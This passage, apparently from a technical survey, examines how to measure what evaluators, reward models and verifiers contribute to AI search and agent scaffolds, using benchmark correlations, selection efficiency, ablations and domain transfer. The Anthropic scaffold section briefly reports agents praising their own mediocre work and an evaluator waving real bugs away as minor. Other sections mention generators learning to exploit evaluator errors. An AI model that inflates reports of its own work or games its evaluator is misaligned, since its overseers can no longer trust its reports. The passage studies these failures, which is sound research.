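Other evidence suggests that separate tests and system tests mostly agree. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three worse ones. They also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers per question, using questions from seven other benchmarks that covered maths, code, factual knowledge and following instructions. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated with its best-of-16 accuracy at 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) similarly reports that reward models with higher scores on its test gave larger best-of-N gains in code and maths.

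This helps anyone who wants to choose a reward model without running every search. It also supports the case for whole-system testing, because if the two kinds of test rank evaluators alike, the separate test does little more than save computation.

The results from Malik and colleagues and from the Qwen team are compatible. RewardBench 2 tests whether an evaluator can pick the best of a few finished answers, which is also its task in best-of-N. ProcessBench tests whether it can find a wrong step. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, and a test that separates good models from bad ones may still fail to distinguish three that score within a point of each other. All the answers in the best-of-16 comparison came from one generator, so the correlation might be weaker with another generator.

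Benchmark scores predict training results less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Results dropped sharply, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models, when the reward model came from a different lineage than the language model or had learned from different prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse training results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also reports a case where the most accurate judge on a fixed test was not the best one to train with.

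*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) provides a counterexample. It compares search agents trained with two different reward models. The agent trained with the model that had higher benchmark accuracy did better, and its share of runs earning high grades was about ten percentage points larger. However, a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

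The most useful test of an evaluator may be one that uses outputs from the developer's own generator. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), retraining an evaluator on checked outputs from the generator made it better at choosing captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy, so a developer who followed the benchmark would have rejected the improvement.

### Finding errors in economics papers

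In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) needed a separate test of their evaluators because they had no system score. Between January and April 2026, their project used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers on the effects of public policies, far more than they could pay experts to review. They wanted AI to check the papers, so they had to find out how good the AI checkers were.

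The CRED benchmark starts from a codebook of the errors that this kind of paper can contain. Each paper in the main pool has a single known error, and recall is the share of these errors that a checker finds. The first reasoning models, around early 2025, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for reaching 50% recall fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

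High recall alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that objects to every sentence will miss no errors. Measuring precision, here the share of reported errors that are real, requires someone to judge each report, and the researchers had an expert do this. They measured it on Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they selected a model, so the 99% recall and the precision figure come from different models. Recall also fell when a paper contained several errors, as poor papers probably do. The checkers' confidence scores were too badly calibrated to show which papers could go without human review.

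These checkers did much better than the graders in Sun and colleagues' study, where the strongest model still missed one flaw in six. This may be partly because the checkers worked from a codebook that specified the kinds of error to look for, and because an economics paper has no answer that a model can work out independently and match.

### Changing only the selector

A developer can measure how much an evaluator contributes to a search with one saved set of answers:

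1. Generate N answers to each task and save them.
2. Label every answer using a grader that plays no part in selection. (Earlier sections showed what happens when one set of tests does both jobs.)
3. From the same saved answers, select by random choice, by majority vote, with the evaluator, and with an oracle that takes a right answer whenever there is one.
4. Calculate the evaluator's *selection efficiency*,

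(evaluator − random) / (oracle − random).

An efficiency of 0 means the evaluator does no better than chance, and 1 means it finds a right answer whenever one exists. A negative value means it does worse than chance.

In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B generated eight answers to each of 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos. Other models received the videos as input and chose among the answers.

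| Selector | Accuracy | Selection efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.6% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 58.9% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-V | 51.8% | −16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.0% | 28% |
| Oracle | 78.8% | 100% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, using the best evaluator achieved (62.0 − 55.6)/(78.8 − 55.6) = 6.4/23.2, or about 28%, of the available gain. A vote with no evaluator could achieve half as much.

Selection efficiency also differs between the two systems in the running example that tied at 79%. With ten draws, the strict evaluator raises its generator's accuracy from 30% to 78%, where an oracle would reach 97%, so its efficiency is 72%. The lenient evaluator raises its generator's accuracy from 60% to 79%, where an oracle would reach almost 100%, so its efficiency is 49%.

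Damaging an evaluator by a known amount can help show the scale of the problem. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) takes a perfect verifier of a small model's answers to grade-school maths problems and flips some of its verdicts at random. Random choice scored 20.9%, and majority voting scored 45.5%, an efficiency of 44%.

| Verdicts flipped | Best-of-32 accuracy | Selection efficiency |
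|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 57% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 14% |
| 50% | 21.1% | 0% |

An evaluator that gave one wrong verdict in ten therefore lost more than two fifths of the possible gain. One that gave three wrong verdicts in ten did much worse than a vote, even though most of its verdicts were right. An evaluator that checked only whether the answer was in the required format scored 21.3%, about the same as chance.

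### Reading the result

Efficiency depends on the evaluator, the generator and N together. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) reports a test on GSM8K in which an answer had to be both correct and in a box. Further training raised the rate at which the generator met both conditions from 30.2% to 64.7%, and coverage with 16 candidates rose from 87.2% to 93.3%. But accuracy after selection fell from 73.4% to 67.3%, and efficiency fell from 76% to 9%.

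The selector may have reached most of its original 76% by choosing answers that had a box. Before the training, only 42% of answers had one, and about 72% of those were right. Choosing any boxed answer would have done almost as well as the selector, at least if the problems were equally hard. After the training, 98% of answers had a box, so the selector had to tell right answers from wrong ones.

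A task gives no information about selection if its attempts all pass or all fail, because every selector gets the same result. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks, and only 36 tasks had both passing and failing attempts. Leaving out the other 53 doesn't change selection efficiency, because they add nothing to its numerator or denominator, but it shows that the comparison rests on 36 tasks. A five-point difference over all 89 tasks is a difference of about 12 points on those 36.

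The fraction is unreliable when the gap between random choice and the oracle is small, especially if outcomes are partly luck. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) covers simulated robot tasks in which the oracle gained only 1.4 points. The researchers repeated the trials for 48 situations with varying outcomes. Only 20 had one candidate action that succeeded both times and another that failed both times. Some of the oracle's gain therefore probably came from picking lucky runs after the fact.

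An average over all tasks can also hide where an evaluator is useful. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that on GSM8K problems where most sampled answers were right, majority voting scored 99.7% and a trained verifier scored 92.7%. Where right answers were in the minority, voting scored 19.3%, slightly below random choice. A developer could reasonably use voting when most answers agree and the evaluator otherwise.

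If the evaluator can answer the question itself, a developer can also compare how well it does when choosing among candidates with how well it does without seeing them. On TempCompass, another set of video questions, *Selecting or Solving?* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 beat the majority vote by 7.9 points when choosing among candidates, and did about a point better still when it answered alone. The developer would have been better off dropping the generator, even though the system score suggested that the evaluator was a good selector.

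### Testing the evaluator's decisions

Selection efficiency measures how much an evaluator gains or loses, but not which answers it gets wrong. For that, the developer needs the true and false acceptance rates on each task. In Iyengar's formula both rates can vary between tasks, and an average may not describe any of the tasks. Suppose that on each of ten tasks the generator is right 30% of the time and the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers. The evaluator accepts 2% of wrong answers on nine tasks and 82% on the tenth. The average false acceptance rate is 10%, as in the running example, which would imply a precision of 79%. The actual precision is 95% on the nine tasks and 32% on the tenth.

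The highest-scoring answers need a labelled sample of their own, because a large search submits almost no others. In the earlier example, where one answer in 1,000 is wrong and outscores all the others, 10,000 saved answers would include about ten such wrong answers. Labelling 100 answers at random would most likely find none of them. Labelling the 100 highest-scoring answers would find them all and show that precision in that group is about 90%.

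Natural samples may contain few errors of the most important kind, so it is worth planting some. The developer inserts one known error into each of a set of sound answers, then mixes in unaltered answers to measure false alarms. Some of the errors should leave the final answer correct, as in Sun and colleagues' test. If an evaluator catches all 60 planted errors of one kind, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such errors.

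*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used artificial explanations with known true scores to test evaluators before training anything against them. An evaluator that checked only the final decision preferred the worse of two explanations 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another evaluator preferred the worse one 20.8% of the time, because it couldn't detect padding and favoured explanations that cited everything.

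Planted errors have to resemble the generator's real ones. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) compared eight evaluator configurations and found that which one came out best depended on the type of wrong answer in the test. Planted errors can also be easier to spot because they read differently from the surrounding text. Sun and colleagues checked for this by having a model write solutions with wrong answers in the style of the originals, and the graders still caught 89% to almost 100% of the errors.

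Developers should keep old failures as well as planting new ones. Cieślak and Łubiński show that a test on fresh outputs can make a perfectly good component look broken once the generator improves. Suppose an answer succeeds only if it meets a format rule and is also right, and a component checks the format without ever making a mistake. If q is the share of failed answers that nevertheless have the right format, the component's AUC for predicting overall success is

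1 − q/2.

On GSM8K, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96 as the generator learned the format, which would lower a perfect format checker's AUC from 0.92 to 0.52. The learned checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it could still tell wrongly formatted answers from successful ones almost perfectly. A developer who responded by retraining the checker on new outputs would have had hardly any badly formatted answers to train on. In a separate experiment on software for reading heart signals, this kind of retraining made the component worse.

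The final labels are worth checking too, even when they come from an independent answer key. Suppose the key gives 50% for random choice, 70% for the evaluator and 90% for the oracle, so that selection efficiency is 50%. People then read the solutions and reject those that reached the right answer by luck, and the three figures fall to 45%, 65% and 75%. The evaluator's accuracy has dropped by five points, but its efficiency has risen to 67%, because many of the right answers it passed over came from solutions that people rejected.

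## What is left when search or scaffolding is cut back?

Developers can also learn what an evaluator contributes by removing or simplifying part of the system and measuring how the rest performs. They might draw fewer samples but keep the evaluator, keep the samples but choose among them at random, or replace the scaffold with a simpler one. The running example shows why these changes measure different things.

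| | One draw | Ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 30% |
| Submit an answer only if the evaluator accepts it | 27% | 78% |

Removing the evaluator from the ten-draw system lowers the score by 48 points, which is how much selection adds with this generator and ten draws. Cutting the draws to one lowers the score by 51 points and leaves the system slightly worse than the generator alone. Replacing the scaffold would change the generator's own 30% score, because the scaffold supplies the generator's tools and instructions, so a lower score could come from the generator, the evaluator or both.

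### Filtering a single attempt

A real coding agent shows the same loss with one draw. In Iyengar's data, which cover 22 attempts at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, the 0.5 threshold mentioned earlier cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the evaluator rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. It accepted about 77% of the correct patches (25.1/32.5).

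This test doesn't measure how the evaluator handles wrong patches. A wrong patch and a blank both score zero, so an evaluator that accepted everything would get the best possible result.

A stricter acceptance threshold is more useful in a larger search. Under the success formula, a single draw succeeds with probability τp, and a stricter threshold can only lower τ, the true acceptance rate. With many draws, the evaluator almost always accepts something, so precision matters most. The table adds a stricter threshold to the running example.

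| Draws | No evaluator | Accepts 90% of right and 10% of wrong answers | Accepts 50% of right and 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 28% |
| 4 | 30% | 64% | 47% |
| 8 | 30% | 77% | 71% |
| 16 | 30% | 79% | 89% |

On the SWE-bench data, no single setting worked well at every search size. For searches of one to 16 attempts, a fixed threshold of 0.5 was on average 2.6 points worse than the best choice, and using no evaluator was 3.6 points worse.

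The loss on single attempts comes from both the evaluator and the rule for deciding what to submit. A system that always submits its highest-scoring patch will submit a single attempt whatever its score. In Iyengar's data, such a system lost nothing with one attempt, and with 16 attempts it beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points.

Filtering can still be worthwhile if wrong answers do harm. With one draw in the running example, the filter removes 3 points of right answers and 63 points of wrong ones, so it is worth using if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a twentieth of the benefit from a right one.

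### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

The Go program AlphaGo Zero is a well-known case of a system tested with its search switched off. Google DeepMind (2017) trained it entirely on games against itself, starting from random play. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then explores possible continuations. At each position, it follows the move with the highest value of

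Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N).

Q is the average estimate for positions reached through a move, P is the network's probability for that move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The program favours the moves the search visited most.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared the full program with a player that always chose the raw network's most probable move. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185 and the raw network 3,055. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games, so a gap of 2,130 implies that the raw network would win fewer than one game in 100,000, if the scale holds over so large a gap.

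The raw player did no search and also ignored the network's estimate of who would win. The ratings therefore measure the combined value of the search and the evaluator, not how much each contributed.

Some of what the search finds stays in the network. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities p match the search's probabilities π, and its estimate v matches the winner z. It minimises

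(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The search usually chooses stronger moves than the raw network, so the network improves by copying it, and the next search starts from better guesses. Without any search, the final network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 with search. Better network design probably accounts for some of this.

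The rules of Go determine the winner, so if the network overrates a position, the games played from it can correct the error. Language models trained against a learned evaluator often have no such independent check on the evaluator's errors.

### What Anthropic removed as its models improved

In March 2026, Anthropic described a scaffold around a language model that builds web applications from a request of a few sentences. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application and grades it. The evaluator is a separate agent because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see it was mediocre.

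Separating the evaluator from the generator didn't remove the leniency. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer who built the system read the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its instructions. This was still much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

Building a tool for making video games with Claude Opus 4.5 cost more than 20 times as much with the full system as with a single agent. The full system's game was playable, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. This comparison changes every part at once, so it doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. The engineer first tried simplifying the system drastically, but the result didn't match the original, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then began removing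 parts one at a time.

| Part | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets, which hand the work to a fresh agent with written notes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as its context filled up | Unnecessary with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints, which build one feature at a time | To keep long builds coherent | Unnecessary with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | To turn a short request into a full specification | Kept, because applications had fewer features without it |
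| Evaluator | To find bugs and missing features | Moved from every sprint to the end of the build |

With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was a waste of money on tasks the model already did reliably, but it still helped on harder ones. In a four-hour, $124 build of a music production program, the evaluator found that users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture sound.

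This evidence comes from individual builds judged by the system's designer. In related web design experiments, the generator's first attempts were better than usual even before the evaluator gave feedback, apparently because the generator's instructions included the grading criteria. A developer who removed the evaluator and the criteria together would therefore overestimate the evaluator's contribution.

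Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the old context resets "dead weight", but a better model can also make part of the scaffold more useful. One example is compaction, in which a model summarises its earlier work to free up space. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, however much compaction the scaffold allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. A developer who tested compaction only on Sonnet 4.5 might have removed it just before it became useful.

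### Comparing whole scaffolds

Researchers have also run the same model in different scaffolds. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used 39 tasks where an agent must reproduce a result from a published paper's code and data. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for fixing software issues. The table gives the lowest and highest scores the two papers report for four models.

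| Model and task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 at medium effort, reproducing results | 51.3% (CORE-Agent) | 97.4% (Codex CLI with up to three helper agents at once) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reproducing results | 82.1% (OpenCode) | 100% (CORE-Agent) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixing issues | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, fixing issues | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6% (OpenHands) |

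CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read 56% of its answers from images of figures, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Across the models, reading a figure worked well when the original code had run properly, but only about half the time when an agent turned to the figure because the code had failed.

Equal overall scores can also hide differences on individual tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of this is probably chance, since each score comes from a single run. The two setups also used different reasoning settings.

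Mini-SWE-agent has only about 100 lines of code but nearly tied with the much larger OpenHands, which suggests that strong models need little scaffolding to fix software issues. Mini-SWE-agent may not suit other work, however. In *AutoLab* (2026), models using it for long optimisation tasks tended to submit too early, so the researchers added instructions to keep going.

There is other evidence that scaffolds can still matter as models improve. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web research and file reading. One scaffold used a single agent, another added a planner and a rater that reviewed progress, and the third wrote a plan before acting. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, gained the most from the structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend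 less on the scaffold. The gap between its best and worst scaffolds was 28 points, or 14 if runs that crashed because of a software fault count as failures. Some of the gap may come from the single-agent scaffold having different tools.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 agent attempts for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing results and 11 of 12 on fixing issues. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. On web tasks, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another.

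Small differences between scaffolds may not mean much. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that a model's scores on the SWE-bench leaderboard typically span 15.6 points across scaffolds. In the only five cases where developers resubmitted the same model with the same scaffold, the scores typically differed by 5.4 points. The 0.8-point gap between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands is much smaller than that.

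None of these comparisons isolates an evaluator. The closest evidence is a correlation in Kapoor and colleagues' logs, where agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This correlation might exist because easier tasks are easier to check. *Beyond the Model* (2026) added parts one at a time to a small coding scaffold. With Qwen3.7-Max, a tool registry added 4.6 points and subagents for specific tasks added 5.9, while general-purpose subagents and context compression lowered the score.

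### Training on answers the evaluator selected

A developer can also remove the search by training its results into the model, as with AlphaGo Zero. The simplest way is to sample many answers, keep those the evaluator accepts, and fine-tune the generator on them. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that this works about as well as reinforcement learning with the same reward, and they prove a result that helps explain why.

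Suppose the reward r is 1 for an answer the evaluator accepts and 0 for any other. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original generator. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

its original probability × e^(r/β).

Accepted answers become more likely relative to rejected ones by a factor of e^(1/β), while the accepted answers keep the same proportions among themselves. As β approaches zero, only accepted answers remain, in the same proportions that rejection sampling would produce.

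| Setting | Accuracy on the first try in the running example |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 30% |
| β = 1 | 48% |
| β = 0.2 | 78% |
| β close to 0 | 79% |

At β = 0.2, the trained model does as well on its first try as the original did with ten draws and the evaluator. But it has the same ceiling. In the limit, 21% of its answers are wrong, and the evaluator accepts all of these wrong answers.

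If the evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it now accepts everything the model writes, so using it to select among new answers doesn't improve accuracy. The model has learned the evaluator's mistakes, but an ablation at this stage would show no loss of accuracy and wrongly suggest that the model no longer needs an evaluator. Another evaluator with the same error rates but independent mistakes could still catch most of the wrong answers and raise accuracy to 97%.

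Random errors are less persistent. Suppose the evaluator has a fresh 10% chance of accepting a wrong answer at every check, instead of always accepting the same tenth of wrong answers. The first round of training has the same 79% limit, but a second round with the same evaluator would raise it to 97%, whereas it would change nothing if the mistakes were consistent.

The theorem describes the best possible policy on one question, but real training usually stops well before reaching it. Dorner and colleagues say that developers routinely use rejection sampling to make training data, mostly for tasks with a single standard verifier. Work that relies on one verifier can't easily show how results change as the evaluator gets worse.

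Some evidence from training suggests that moderate differences between evaluators may not matter much. Malik and colleagues trained about equally good language models using reward models with quite different benchmark scores. An evaluator can also become less useful after training even if the generator hasn't learned its mistakes. In Cieślak and Łubiński's GSM8K test, selection efficiency collapsed because the generator had learned the correct answer format.

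### When parts depend on each other

In the first table of this section, the evaluator and the extra draws together raise the generator's accuracy by 48 points. Removing the evaluator lowers accuracy by 48 points, and removing the extra draws lowers it by 51. Removing either one loses the whole gain because neither helps without the other, so there is no correct way to divide the 48 points between them.

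The same thing happens to a lesser degree in real scaffolds. In *Harness^2* (2026), an improved scaffold raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on a set of coding, web and office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8.

| Removed from the improved scaffold | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt changes | 79.3 | 1.5 |
| Skills | 75.5 | 5.3 |
| Scripts | 77.1 | 3.7 |

The losses add up to 10.5 points, more than the whole improvement of 8.4. The researchers also didn't re-tune the scaffold after each removal, so a scaffold built without skills from the start might have lost less than 5.3 points.

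Parts that duplicate each other cause the opposite error. If a system requires approval from two identical evaluators, removing either one changes nothing. A developer who tested them one at a time would conclude both were useless, even though removing both would lower accuracy from 79% to 30%.

Testing parts of a scaffold in combination can reveal how they depend on each other. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested a scaffold with a ledger and a file of lessons from earlier work. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the ledger alone was no better than having neither, but the two together raised the score by 0.076 on development tasks and 0.092 on held-out tasks. The choice of tasks also mattered. With a 4-billion-parameter model, removing a check at the end of each run did not lower the score on development tasks but lowered it by 0.077 on held-out tasks.

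The number of ways to switch parts on or off grows from four with two parts to 1,024 with ten. Small tests also make the comparisons noisy. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 0.267 on 15 tasks, or only four tasks. Noise in a single trial reached 0.133.

It is often easier to count the errors that a part is supposed to prevent. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) did this for an agent on 241 simulated science tasks. One part of the agent checked each action for mistakes before the agent carried it out. The errors it targeted appeared in 30 tasks without the check and in none with it. This shows that the check prevents those errors, even if other parts would later repair some of them and the final score barely changes.

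Part of a scaffold can also raise the score for the wrong reason. One scaffold for TAU-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, gave the model worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues found that these examples included tasks from the benchmark itself, so they excluded the scaffold from their analysis. In an ablation, the gain from the leaked answers would have looked like a benefit of giving the model examples.

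## Does an evaluator hold up with a new generator, domain or opponent?

Developers measure an evaluator's error rates on particular generators and tasks. Those rates may change when the developer upgrades the generator, moves to another subject, or faces someone looking for the evaluator's mistakes. A scaffold that contains leaked benchmark answers will also do worse on new tasks, but an evaluator can do worse without any leak.

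### A stronger generator behind the same tests

Iyengar measured how often the original HumanEval tests accepted wrong programs from 17 models. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. They generally accepted a larger share of wrong programs from models with higher single-try accuracy (rank correlation 0.97). On MBPP+, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

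This need not contradict the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong, because Iyengar's rate is a share of the wrong programs and theirs is a share of the accepted ones. Suppose a weak and a strong model each write 1,000 programs, and the tests accept every right program.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs | 100 | 900 |
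| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 18 | 30 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted | 2% | 30% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 15% | 3% |

The strong model's incorrect programs pass the tests much more often, probably because its mistakes mostly involve unusual inputs that short test suites leave out. But it makes so few mistakes that an accepted program is still more likely to be right.

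Not every upgrade helps this much. If the true acceptance rate stays the same, precision rises only if the generator's odds of being right grow by a larger factor than the false acceptance rate. In the running example, suppose a new generator is right 50% of the time instead of 30%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. If the evaluator still accepts 10% of wrong answers, precision rises from 79% to 90%. If the evaluator accepts 30% of them, precision falls to 75%, so a large search gives worse results with the better generator.

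On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, precision rose with the strength of the generator, so switching to a stronger generator and keeping the same tests would have improved the output. But the tests caught 98.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and only 69% of GPT-4o's. If a team had cut back on human review because its tests caught nearly all of the weaker generator's wrong programs, it could no longer rely on that catch rate after the switch.

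### Scores that shift with the generator

Iyengar found a similar effect in reward models, but it had a simpler remedy. Two generators, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, answered MATH-500 problems, and 19 reward models scored the answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 reward models accepted the stronger generator's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar re-tuned the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine accepted the stronger generator's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce.

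The reward models seem to have given higher scores to all of the stronger generator's answers, both right and wrong. Suppose scores follow bell curves, and a threshold passes 90% of an old generator's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If every score from a new generator is 0.6 standard deviations higher, the same threshold passes 97% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. Raising the threshold by 0.6 standard deviations restores the original rates.

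Best-of-N wouldn't need this correction, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which sample scores highest. A pass-or-fail test suite can't be corrected this way because it has no threshold to raise, so the developer would have to write more tests.

The count of nine in 19 means only that the effect no longer had a consistent direction. Individual reward models may still have become better or worse. The two generators also came from the same family and answered the same problems.

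### Maths evaluators in law and biology

A new subject can cause problems that a new threshold won't fix. Earlier results showed signs of this. For example, Weaver's scores on GPQA were poor in Iyengar's analysis, and guided search had larger losses on difficulty levels left out of training.

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested maths-trained process reward models in 14 fields. They took up to 150 multiple-choice questions per field from MMLU-Pro and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each. They compared a plain majority vote with a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores. The table shows the gain from weighting, in percentage points, for two evaluators. Math-Shepherd learned from automatic labels, and the Qwen evaluator from the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues.

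| Field | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 |

The evaluators helped in maths and maths-heavy sciences but helped little elsewhere. The Qwen evaluator's gain in law amounts to about half a question.

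Weighted voting can also hide a poor evaluator. If the evaluator's scores are uninformative, the weights roughly cancel out and the result stays close to the majority vote, so even a useless evaluator would show a gain near zero over that vote. Best-of-N with the same evaluator would do much worse, because it would in effect pick an answer at random.

Zeng and colleagues then trained an evaluator on solutions from all 14 fields, with step labels from a larger language model. In law, it improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen evaluator. Its training and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, so the result shows that training in a field helps in that field, but not that the evaluator would work in fields it wasn't trained on.

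The method also needs questions with known answers. The researchers estimated by hand that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. When they removed the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the labelling prompt, agreement with their own checks fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions that the full prompt had marked as correct.

Selection results also depend on the generator, so it helps to test directly whether evaluators can find errors. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems from 15 language models. People marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution. Process reward models were much worse at finding errors on these problems than in maths. They tended to miss errors, while general-purpose language models tended to report too many.

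For evaluators that give scores, the researchers had tuned a separate threshold in each field on 40 labelled solutions. Tuning the threshold had worked for a new generator, but it wasn't enough for a new subject. One likely reason is that the mistakes differ. In biology, 43.5% of the errors were false claims about the subject, which an evaluator trained on maths has had little training to detect. But general-purpose models also did worse outside maths, so some of the drop may be because these errors are harder to find.

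### Which evaluators carry over best

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared four types of evaluator, which scored either whole solutions or each step, and either gave a score directly or wrote out their checks first. Among evaluators that gave a score directly, those that scored each step did better in maths, but the two types did about equally well after training on the 14 MMLU-Pro fields. Evaluators that wrote out a check of the whole solution did best overall, and those that wrote out a check of each step did worst.

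This result covered five generators, although the evaluators had trained on solutions from only one of them. The researchers also tried the evaluators on medical and legal exams without further training, and those that wrote out their checks again did better than those that gave a score directly. They reported exam results for only two of the generators, because the other three did worse than random guessing. Writing out checks for whole solutions also took more than 100 times as long as giving a score.

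Lee and colleagues think step-by-step evaluators do badly outside maths partly because solutions there are often longer. If an evaluator rejects a solution at the first step it judges to be wrong, a longer solution gives it more chances to make a mistake. Under their assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of its score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of a whole-solution evaluator stays bounded.

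Longer solutions also have more chances to recover from a mistake. About 15% of the solutions in ProcessBench contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and step-by-step evaluators tended to reject these. Lee and colleagues count these rejections as failures because they grade the final answer. The Qwen team used the same type of solution to show that many process reward models miss wrong steps. Whether an evaluator should accept these solutions depends on whether the developer needs sound reasoning or only the right answer, so two developers could reasonably choose different evaluators for the same field.

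Different training data may help evaluators work in new domains. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated about a million steps of planning puzzles, such as moving stacked blocks into a given order. A program can check exactly whether each move is legal and leads towards the goal, so nobody has to label the steps. Adding these puzzles to maths training data improved step scoring in maths and outside it. *ContextPRM* (2025) also reports consistent gains outside maths from training an evaluator to judge whether each step follows from the ones before it.

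Training an evaluator on puzzles alone is much less effective than training it on maths. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on 20,000 examples of symbolic reasoning raised an evaluator's average ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on maths, scored 73.5.

### An AI verifier on open problems

For problems with no known solution, mathematicians have also graded answers that an AI verifier approved. The website Erdős Problems lists conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, researchers led by Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems it then listed as open to Aletheia, an agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia includes a verifier that checks arguments in ordinary language. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how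 many answers remained after each stage.

| Stage | Answers |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 |

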